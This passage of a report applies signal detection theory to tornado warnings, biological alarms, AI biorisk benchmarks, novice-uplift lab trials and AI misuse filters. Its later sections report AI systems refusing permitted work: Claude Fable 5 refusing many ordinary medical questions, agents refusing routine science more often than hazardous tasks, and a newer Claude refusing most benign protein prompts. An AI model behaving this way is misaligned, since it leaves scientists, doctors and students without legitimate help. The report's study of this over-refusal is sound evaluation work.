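Friedman and the Canadian researchers probably disagree because they studied different kinds of work. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own subjects for readers who would hold them to account, whereas Friedman's officials answered quick questions on many topics. He says his data reflect intuition, not finished analysis. He also cites two smaller studies of American analysts. One, of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation, found that analysts were overconfident at first but improved over time. The other, of 99 forecasts, found that analysts were overconfident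 on some subjects and underconfident on others.

### Warning people against one bias

Some of Friedman's officials first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been badly overconfident. These 689 officials averaged a Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not read it (lower is better). About 91% of the improvement came from less extreme answers. The training improved calibration, but there is little sign that it improved discrimination. Even the trained group scored worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%.

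Mandel and Tetlock (2018) had warned about this kind of lesson in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*. They argue that intelligence training tries to reduce bias without asking in which direction analysts currently err. Courses warn against overconfidence and almost ignore underconfidence. Analysts may respond by becoming less confident in everything, replacing one bias with the other. Warnings against confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes, might likewise lead to endless second-guessing. Mandel and Tetlock offer both effects as hypotheses to test.

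Friedman's experiment fits part of their argument, since his officials mostly became less confident across the board. This helped because they had been overconfident. Friedman's advice to treat a likely outcome as closer to 60% than 90% would have made the Canadians' forecasts worse. If an event that an analyst rates at 90% actually happens 99% of the time, lowering the forecast to 60% raises the expected Brier score from 0.018 to 0.162, about nine times worse. An agency therefore needs to measure its own analysts' errors before it chooses which bias to warn them about.

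### Both errors in the tornado record

Neither Friedman nor the Canadian researchers followed an agency's threshold over time, so they could not have observed a beta shift. A shift would be easier to observe in tornado warnings. A tornado usually leaves damage, and a warning expires within about an hour, so the US National Weather Service can count both its misses and its false alarms.

*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) applies signal detection theory to the warning record from 1986 to 2016. The table shows its figures for selected years.

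| Year | Warning before the tornado | Warning only after it had formed | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1995 | 53% | 7% | 40% |
| 2003 | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2013 | 53% | 12% | 35% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

From 1986 to 2003, the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance nearly tripled. From 1986 to 2011, the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no tornado follows, slowly fell. This ratio is 1 minus the predictive value and differs from the false alarm rate. If forecasters had only lowered their threshold, the ratio should have risen, so most of the gain must have come from better sensitivity. *NWS Tornado Warning History*, a page from the National Severe Storms Laboratory, links the changes to new radars and to guidance from the tornado research project VORTEX.

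In 2012, advance warnings became less common, the false alarm ratio fell, and a larger share of warnings came after the tornado had formed. These changes suggest that forecasters were waiting for stronger evidence. Brooks and Correia see an apparent new emphasis on avoiding false alarms. They found that changes in tornado strength explained less than 10% of the fall in advance warnings. Most of the fall came from weak tornadoes.

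But the Weather Service also shortened its standard warning in 2012, and warnings became about four minutes shorter. A shorter warning gives a tornado less time to appear, so some of what looks like a stricter threshold may be a change in what counts as a hit. The record also does not show that blame for false alarms caused the threshold to change, as the beta-shift cycle would require.

Calculating a d′ for tornado warnings is hard because nobody counts the storms that forecasters correctly ignored. Glahn (2005) raised this problem in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future*, a comment on Brooks's earlier version of the analysis (2004). Brooks had to assume a plausible number of correctly ignored storms.

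The estimate of d′ depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose there are 1,000 tornadoes, forecasters warn of 700 of them, and 75% of all warnings are false, which makes 2,100 false alarms. If there were 10,000 storms without tornadoes, the false alarm rate would be 21% and d′ would be 1.3. If there were 100,000, the rate would be 2.1% and d′ would be 2.6. The estimated sensitivity doubles although the forecasters and their warnings are the same. Comparisons of d′ between years are more reliable than its absolute values, provided the number of threatening storms does not change much.

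With 10,000 harmless storms, a stricter threshold that reduced hits from 700 to 500 would cut false alarms from 2,100 to about 920, but the false alarm ratio would drop only from 75% to 65%. Brooks (2020) notes that when events are rare, changing the threshold changes the hit rate a great deal but the false alarm ratio only a little. A manager who demanded a much lower ratio without better sensitivity would therefore lose many hits for a small drop in the ratio.

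### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Many safety officials worry about a "cry-wolf effect", in which people stop responding to real alarms after hearing too many false ones. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so the effect should show up there if it exists.

Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), studied deaths and injuries up to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the local ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They estimate that the fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

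Longer lead times also reduced casualties, by about as much as false alarms increased them. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms in return for more hits. If so, the threshold at the time was already loose enough, and loosening it further would have helped only if forecasters had better evidence. Simmons later told the Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that there was merit in reducing false alarms even if forecasters missed some storms or gave less notice.

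These results come from comparing places, not from observing people's responses to warnings. Areas with many false alarms could also differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as access to shelter. Other studies of public response have given mixed results, and it remains uncertain how much false alarms discourage people from taking cover. One difficulty is that people define false alarms differently. If a tornado touches down a few miles outside the warning area, the warning may count as false in official statistics, while a resident who saw the damage may think it was justified.

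The action threshold can include lost trust as an added cost of each false alarm. Suppose each false alarm makes 1% of people ignore alarms for the next five years, and an alarm that everyone heeded would save 1,000 people. If attacks happen once in 50 years, the chance of one during those five years is about 10%, so each false alarm leads to one extra death on average (1% × 1,000 × 10%). At $10 million a life, this adds $10 million to the $2 million cost of closing a station in the earlier example. An alarm with odds of 1 to 137 would then justify closure only if closing the station would save more than 164 people, instead of 27. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured them for biological alarms, but the calculation shows that even a small loss of trust could cost more than the closure itself.

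### From tornadoes to biological attacks

Some lessons from tornado warnings apply to biological ones. Managers of both systems can trade misses for false alarms by moving a threshold, and they must assume or define the number of harmless cases before they can calculate sensitivity.

The most important difference between tornado and biological warnings is how often the events happen. Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 70% to 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 90 events before the change and 90 after it. The United States has more than 1,000 tornadoes in a typical year, so the Weather Service can record that many in months. If a biological attack happened once every 50 years, recording 90 would take 4,500 years. A biological warning system's hit rate could therefore fall a lot without anyone noticing.

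Biological alarms also take longer to confirm than tornado warnings. A tornado warning is settled by the time it expires, but after a BioWatch alarm, investigators must still find out whether anyone released the agent. If they find no patients and no culprit, they may be unable to rule out a small or failed attack. An unresolved alarm is hard to count as either a hit or a false alarm, and people may draw different lessons from it.

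The cry-wolf evidence is harder to apply to biological warnings because the audience and the response are different. Many residents of tornado country have heard warnings before, and taking shelter takes a few minutes. Few people have ever received a biological warning, and the response could be a course of antibiotics or a closed station. BioWatch alarms also reach a committee of officials before they reach the public. If false alarms cause distrust in that committee, they would do so among a small group who remember the earlier alarms, and the tornado studies did not examine such a group.

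The rarity of biological attacks would also make the beta-shift cycle lopsided. False alarms occur regularly, as BioWatch's 149 did, and each gives critics something to complain about, whereas there are almost no attacks to miss. Most of the pressure would therefore be for a stricter threshold, perhaps for decades, until an attack reversed it. DHS adopted a stricter cutoff in 2011 after eight years of false alarms, which fits this pattern, but one change in one programme is not enough to establish it.

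## How well tests of AI models separate dangerous from harmless ones

Companies that build large AI models test whether each new one could help someone make a biological weapon. These tests are also detectors, in which the signal is a model that would materially help someone cause biological harm, the noise is a model that would not, and the evidence is a test score or the result of a trial with people. A developer raises an alarm by adding safeguards or delaying a release. A miss puts a dangerous model into public use without added safeguards, and a false alarm deprives scientists of a useful tool.

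The rarity of real threats is less of a problem for tests of AI models than for air samplers. A developer tests a handful of models a year, and any of them might plausibly be dangerous, so even a mediocre test could have fair predictive value.

Nobody has a set of AI models known to be dangerous, comparable to a laboratory's samples known to contain a pathogen, so nobody can directly measure the hit rate of a capability test. Estimates of the test's d′ therefore rely on indirect evidence.

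### When nearly every model passes

The best-known test for biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) from SecureBio. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory virology, especially working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio gave the same questions to virologists, so a developer can report how many of those virologists a model outscores.

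In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every virologist who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. GPT-5.5 also ranked above the human experts on three related tests, which cover molecular biology, high-concern pathogens and rare expert knowledge. Models that anyone can download are not far behind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam, the company's first such model, among the highest performers on a text-only version of the virology test.

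If a developer raises an alarm whenever a model beats the typical virologist, and nearly all leading models do, harmless models trigger the alarm almost as often as dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then close to 1.

Raising the pass mark doesn't help if dangerous and harmless models get similar scores. The next table uses invented figures for a benchmark on which harmless models average 85% and dangerous ones 87%, with a standard deviation of 4 points in both groups, so d′ is 0.5.

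| Pass mark | Dangerous models that reach it | Harmless models that reach it | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 1.005 |
| 86% | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 93% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.9 |

The lowest threshold flags almost every model. A flag at the highest threshold is somewhat stronger evidence of danger, but that threshold misses 93% of the dangerous models. The same questions might have separated dangerous from harmless models well a few years earlier, when models differed more. A benchmark's d′ therefore depends on the models tested as well as on its questions.

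Item response theory, a method from educational testing, shows how much a question loses as it becomes too easy. It gives each test taker an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a slope a, which describes how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The information a question provides about ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the test taker's chance of answering correctly and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test takers. This is greatest when P is 50%. It falls to about a fifth of that maximum at 95% and about a twenty-fifth at 99%, so 100 questions that a model gets right 99% of the time provide about as much information as four that it gets right half the time.

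*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies the method to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, answered by 192 language models, and reports that 1–3% of the questions are enough to predict a model's performance. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it on biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a group of harder ones still does. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real risks.

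GPT-5.5's score of 52.0% also leaves room for higher scores, so a developer could set a higher threshold even though the comparison with human experts has hit its ceiling. But nobody knows whether a model that scores 60% is more dangerous than one that scores 45%.

Models' scores differ more on newer benchmarks. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading models the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The models met between 18% and 41% of the marking criteria. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks with raw experimental data, because questions based on figures chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily work.

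These benchmarks can rank models again, but a ranking is useful for biosecurity only if it measures a skill that would-be attackers lack. *LabBench* draws on drug discovery and genomics, and a model could improve at both without making an attack any easier. Epoch AI, a research institute, makes a similar point about the older tests. Every publicly described biorisk benchmark it reviewed had saturated rapidly, but benchmarks leave out so much of real laboratory work that it is hard to know what the saturation implies for the risk.

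### Trials with novices

A trial can measure the danger more directly by testing people instead of models. Researchers give some participants an AI model and others only the internet, then compare their results. The increase in success due to the model is called uplift.

AI models help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the sets using only the internet, and novices with AI outperformed them on three.

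Laboratory evidence was scarce until 2026. Earlier hands-on studies had at most about ten participants or were brief, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They ran a much larger trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

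Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had five tasks, three of which were the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from. The table combines the trial's main result with the rates for each task in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

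| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

Hong and colleagues chose the measure in the last row as their main outcome before the trial began. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial found no significant uplift. No difference on a single task was significant, although cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture difference was significant (80% against 63%), but the researchers did not correct for having made several comparisons.

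After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance that it helps at all. People with AI also got further through the tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. These analyses suggest a modest benefit, but the pooled model deserves less weight than a planned analysis because the researchers chose it after the main result had proved uninformative.

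### How large an effect the trial could detect

A trial is a detector, and its d′ depends on the size of the effect it has to find. Suppose the signal is a completion rate of 13.2%, double the internet group's 6.6%, and the noise is no effect. The evidence is the gap between the groups' completion rates, which would average 6.6 percentage points if the rate doubled. In groups of this size, chance would make that gap vary with a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, so d′ is 6.6 divided by 4.8, or about 1.4.

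The researchers used a one-sided test with a false alarm rate of 5%. At that cutoff, a detector with a d′ of 1.4 has a hit rate of about 39%, which is the trial's statistical power. The more common two-sided test would have had only about 28% power. The researchers themselves calculated 36% power for a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect than a doubling of the rate.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, which would have given a d′ of about 3 and a power of 90%. But the tasks proved much harder than the pilot work and expert advice had suggested. Only nine people finished in all, so chance could hide a real effect, and Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants can change such a result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. A trial with the same completion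 rates would need about 250 people in each group for a power of 80%, or about 320 with a two-sided test.

The power also determines how much a null result (no significant difference) should change anyone's mind. The probability of a null result is 1 minus the power if the effect is real, and 95% if there is no effect. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. The table applies the same normal approximation to four possible effects.

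| True effect of AI | Completion rate with AI | d′ | Power | Likelihood ratio of a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 9.2% | 0.6 | 15% | 0.90 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 1.4 | 39% | 0.64 |
| 3 times | 19.7% | 2.5 | 79% | 0.22 |
| 5 times | 32.9% | 4.3 | over 99% | below 0.01 |

If a doubling and no effect seemed equally likely before the trial, learning only that the trial found nothing significant should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 39%. The actual counts are stronger evidence, because a doubling would rarely leave the AI group behind. Four people finished in the AI group and five in the comparison group, a result about 0.4 times as likely under a doubling as under no effect. This lowers the probability from 50% to 28%.

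That is too high to call the models safe if a doubling would be dangerous. It doesn't support calling them dangerous either, since the evidence points mildly the other way. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues cut their median risk estimate by a third after learning the result, which is roughly in proportion to the evidence. To be careful, a developer can still treat a model as dangerous, but that changes only its criterion for calling a model dangerous.

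The same trial would almost certainly have detected a fivefold uplift, so its null result all but excludes an effect of that size for these models and these novices. Whether the trial was sensitive therefore depends on how much help counts as "material", just as the number of false alarms at BioWatch depended on whether the system was meant to detect DNA or an attack. To learn from a trial, developers need to name the smallest uplift that would worry them before they decide how many people to recruit.

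### From laboratory tasks to real harm

Even a perfectly precise trial would measure uplift on laboratory tasks, which is a proxy for the ability to cause harm and could overstate or understate the danger. The trial gave novices a working laboratory and supplies, which attackers would have to obtain without attracting attention. The researchers also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so nobody had to carry a project from start to finish. On the other hand, participants had only about 156 hours and could not study at home or ask another person for help, limits that a determined group would not face.

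A trial can be good at detecting which models help novices in the laboratory but much worse at detecting which are dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trial flags 80% of the models that help novices and 5% of those that don't, which is a d′ of 2.5. Suppose also that 90% of dangerous models help novices in the laboratory, but that 30% of harmless ones do too, because attackers using them would fail at some step that the trial left out. The trial then flags 72.5% of dangerous models and 27.5% of harmless ones, so its d′ for danger is 1.2. With unlimited participants, it would make no errors about laboratory uplift, but it would still flag 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, and its d′ for danger would be only 1.8. Beyond a certain point, making the task more realistic improves a test more than adding participants does.

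A trial with novices alone would miss the danger of a model helping more experienced people. Novices are numerous, but people with some training need less help to succeed. After about 22 hours of conversation with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, three SecureBio scientists found that the models usually withheld practical detail, which probably limits what novices gain. They thought experienced people might still benefit from help with research direction and finding bottlenecks.

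### How quickly a result goes out of date

Hong and colleagues tested models available in mid-2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and the researchers gave participants access to them on days 28 and 35. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. The researchers warn that the results may not fairly estimate the worst case, because models, the tools built on them and people's skill at using them all keep improving.

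*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the trial's records of how the AI group did in the cloning task, and gives a reason to expect a different result from newer models. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, which is the kind of problem an AI model should be able to solve. The original analysis recorded 56 of the 60 people who requested supplies as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

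By the new count, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the work by hand was thus as high as 41%, instead of the 21% the original count implied. If all 60 had started correctly and done equally well, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished the task, or 32%, compared with 18% of the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work, and better advice might not have reached everyone. But it suggests that wrong advice from the models, as well as poor lab skills, held the novices back.

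Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift, but they base this prediction on transcripts and tests on a computer. No public laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with 2026 models.

Null results go out of date faster than positive ones. If a model from 2025 had clearly helped novices, a more capable successor without safeguards would probably help them too. If a model doesn't help them, a later one still might, so each new release makes the earlier null result less reassuring.

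A trial that could detect modest uplift needs hundreds of people and takes months. SecureBio had the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for about a week, which was long enough to run a set of benchmarks but not an eight-week trial. As a result, the evidence available when a model is released tends to come from the tests least connected to real harm.

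## AI misuse filters: refusing more or telling requests apart

Developers usually add safeguards that refuse dangerous requests when they judge that a model could help with a biological weapon. They can train the model to decline and run a separate filter that blocks requests or answers. Both safeguards are detectors, with harmful requests as the signal and legitimate ones as the noise. Refusing a harmful request is a hit, and answering one is a miss, which may help someone who intends an attack. Refusing a legitimate biology request is a false alarm, which leaves a scientist, doctor or student without an answer.

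A model that refuses more harmful requests than its predecessor may be better at recognising them, or it may simply refuse more of everything.

### What system prompts change

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, calculated d′ and c for 13 language models. They sent each model the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's request. Some of the eight kinds of prompt told the model to answer where possible, to refuse unsafe requests, or to ask when the user's intent was unclear. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a rule for doubtful cases. Ten of the models, all free to download, received 600 harmful and 250 safe requests.

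The kind of prompt affected the criterion (c) much more than d′. Its partial η², the share of variation it explains once the other factors are accounted for, was 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′. The average c was 0.55 under "answer" prompts and 0.30 under "refuse" prompts, and it was lower under "refuse" prompts for all 13 models. Making the prompts more explicit lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

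For a model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average in the study, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises the hit rate from 74% to 81% and the false alarm rate from 4.1% to 6.9%. Out of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe requests, the model refuses 75 more of the harmful ones and 27 more of the safe ones.

The choice of model mattered far more for sensitivity. Among the ten models that received all 850 requests, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. At the study's average criterion of 0.43, the least sensitive model would refuse 52% of harmful requests and 18% of safe ones, while the most sensitive would refuse 86% of harmful requests and 2.6% of safe ones.

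The requests were general, so the study does not show how well any model recognises dangerous biology. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the three leading commercial models only 28 to 30 requests each. A model that made no mistakes on 20 safe and 8 harmful requests would get a d′ of 3.6, a value set entirely by the correction for perfect rates. Pooling replies across prompt versions raises that ceiling without adding new requests, so the 4.08 reported for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is weak evidence of its true sensitivity. The main finding, that prompts affect the criterion more than d′, is better supported, because it held when the researchers compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests (0.215 against 0.060).

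The scoring counts only an outright refusal as an alarm, so a reply that offers a harmless alternative to a harmful request counts as a miss. An AI model sorted the replies into categories, and a human who checked 105 of them agreed with 69% of its labels. Most of the disagreements were over these harmless alternatives.

### The same task with three kinds of protein

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 protein-design prompts, grouped into 47 sets of three. Each set poses the same task for three proteins: an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms ("dual-use"). Each model received each prompt five times.

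The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts. The table lists seven of the models, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates. The calculation treats dual-use prompts as harmful, which may not be right, and adds half a case to each count because two of the models refused every dual-use prompt.

| Model | All prompts refused | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
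| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100% | 76.6% | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 100% | 32.9% | 3.3 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 42.1% | 4.3% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most but could barely tell the benign prompts from the dual-use ones. Weidener and colleagues rank the models by Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Grok 4.20 ranks first at 0.787 but only seventh by refusal rate.

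The ranking by d′ is less clear. Claude Opus 4.5 has a higher d′ than Grok 4.20, but its value depends on the correction because its hit rate is 100%. If its hit rate were 98.4%, the lower end of the study's confidence interval, its d′ would be 2.6, slightly below Grok's.

Claude Opus 4.7 has a J of 0.23, 65% lower than Opus 4.5's 0.67. The newer model refused more than twice as many benign prompts, while refusals of dual-use prompts were already at 100% and could not rise. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration. But J changes with the criterion, so the fall does not prove that sensitivity declined. If d′ had stayed at 3.3, a model that refused 76.6% of benign prompts would refuse 99.997% of dual-use ones. The 235 dual-use replies per model are too few to distinguish that from the 99.8% that the correction gives Opus 4.5.

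The borderline prompts are more informative because neither version refused all of them. Refusals rose from 91.9% to 96.2%, too small an increase to match the jump in benign refusals. The d′ between benign and borderline prompts fell from 1.8 to 1.1, which suggests some loss of sensitivity. But the only borderline prompts that Anthropic's models answered were about writing analysis scripts, so the refusals probably don't follow the smooth bell curves that d′ assumes. Whatever the cause, researchers with legitimate requests met many more refusals, with no measurable gain in safety.

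Refusals of benign prompts also depended on the type of task. Anthropic's four models together refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of those to design an enzyme, although all the targets were human proteins.

To test whether instructions affected refusals, Weidener and colleagues repeated 36 of the prompts on five models with different system prompts. When the system prompt told Amazon Nova Pro to refuse if in doubt, its refusals rose from under 1% to 86.7%. A third of the prompts were benign, so even if the model refused all of the others, it must have refused at least 60% of the benign ones. The instruction caused a large shift in the criterion, like the "refuse" prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study. The refusal rates of the two Claude models in this test varied by less than seven percentage points across the new system prompts.

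### One filter that may have improved

For a larger test, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, had specialists write 542 biology prompts. The researchers, most of them at SecureBio, think models should refuse 398 of these when they come from the general public and answer the other 144. They sent each prompt ten times to each of 52 models. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, but most answered more than 98% of the harmless ones.

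Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most dangerous prompts, but it also refused 23.7% of the harmless ones. These rates give a d′ of 2.5 and a c of −0.5. Most of its false alarms were on harmless questions about risky subjects, which the researchers included to test where models draw the line, so its false alarm rate on everyday biology is probably lower.

Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models in July 2026, weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5%, while its refusal rate for harmless ones changed by at most about two percentage points. None of its refusals in the first run came from the provider's filter, but almost all of them did in the second. The researchers see this as evidence that a model can become safer without becoming less useful.

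Better sensitivity is the more likely explanation, but this conclusion depends on a very low false alarm rate, which a set of 144 harmless prompts is too small to measure well. If Gemini had refused 1% of the harmless prompts in May, a lower threshold alone, with d′ unchanged, would have raised that to nearly 6% by July, which the test would have shown. If it had refused only 0.2% in May, the same threshold change would have raised the rate to 1.6%, which is within the observed drift.

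Two other models refused fewer dangerous prompts in July. GPT-5.5 dropped from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%, again with little change on the harmless prompts. A stricter criterion for refusing could explain both declines, since these models already refused few harmless prompts. Refusal rates can therefore go out of date within weeks, even when the model's name stays the same.

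### Refusals of ordinary science

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out research tasks in several steps. They ran 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. The agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. If every routine task is legitimate, d′ is negative for those combinations, and a refusal is weak evidence that a task is harmless.

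The combinations that refused more of the hazardous tasks also refused more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91, as one would expect if the systems differed mainly in their criterion. Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had worked on the task. The task writers hid the danger in the hazardous tasks, so the results show how filters handle difficult cases, not how often they catch harmful requests in general. Wintermute and colleagues say that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so a cautious developer might want to refuse some of them.

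Refusals of ordinary medical questions are easier to classify. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on several standard tests with known answers. The model refused 17.4% of 1,273 medical exam questions, 20.0% of 1,000 questions about research abstracts, and 99.4% of 1,122 requests to diagnose a rare disease. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any of these tests.

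The questions were not too hard for Fable 5, which was right on 96.6% of the exam questions it answered. The other three models all correctly answered most of the questions it missed or refused. About 92% of the exam questions it refused came from the basic science part, compared with 45% of those it answered. After the rare-disease prompt was reworded to remove the clinical role, Fable 5 still refused 91% of the cases it had refused before. It also answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder, and refused a third.

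These are false alarms, but d′ can't be calculated from them alone, because the tests contain no harmful requests. If a filter that refuses 20% of harmless questions also refuses 99.9% of harmful ones, its d′ is 3.9. If it refuses only 90% of the harmful ones, its d′ is 2.1. The first filter would be sensitive but have a very low threshold, while the second would be much less sensitive.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the refusal. Okonkwo and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's documentation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over when a request triggers Fable 5's safeguards. If that worked, users who met a false alarm would still get an answer, but from the older model. In the tests, however, all 1,945 refusals came back under Fable 5's name, with no answer from the older model.

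### When a "harmful" label is wrong

Every hit rate in these studies depends on someone's decision about which requests are harmful. The dual-use prompts in *RefusalBench* are the clearest problem because they have a legitimate research purpose. Scientists study toxins to make antitoxins, for example, and pathogen proteins to make vaccines. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether refusals of these prompts were justified without independent experts to judge each one.

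If half of the dual-use prompts are legitimate research and Grok 4.20 refuses those as often as the others, its hit rate is still 82%. But its false alarm rate over all legitimate prompts, benign and dual-use, rises from 3% to 29%, and its d′ drops from 2.8 to 1.5. If all of the dual-use prompts were legitimate, every refusal would be a false alarm and the test would contain no signal. Models that seemed careless for answering these prompts might then have been right to do so.

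Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 control prompts with no legitimate purpose, which any well-designed model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of these but only 17% of the dual-use prompts. Its d′ is 0.8 when the dual-use prompts are the signal and 3.5 when the control prompts are. GPT-5.4 Mini's d′ fell from 1.5 to 0.5 with the same change, because it refused only 11% of the control prompts. Changing which prompts count as the signal therefore reverses the ranking of the two models. Neither ranking shows which model is better, since the control prompts come from a separate set of templates and may be easier to recognize as dangerous.

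The labels in *BioTIER* are more careful, because specialists reviewed each prompt in three rounds and had to agree on its label. Marshall and colleagues still describe the classification as partly subjective. They want models to refuse 398 of the prompts, but would let verified scientists get answers to 149 of those. The correct label for these 149 depends on who is asking as well as what they ask.

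A filter that reads only the text is limited in how sensitive it can be, because attackers and legitimate users can send the same request. If a virologist and an attacker send exactly the same words, the likelihood ratio of the text depends only on how often each group sends such a request. A more accurate filter of this kind can't improve on that, and lowering the threshold would refuse both people.

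A miss also does not necessarily provide uplift. Marshall and colleagues count any substantive answer to a dangerous prompt as a miss, even if it is incomplete or wrong. Nine of the 18 leading models in *RefusalBench* often gave partial help with dual-use prompts, and nobody has yet measured how useful that help was. A filter could therefore have a low hit rate on a benchmark even if the answers it lets through contribute little to an attack.

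### Filtering when almost every request is legitimate

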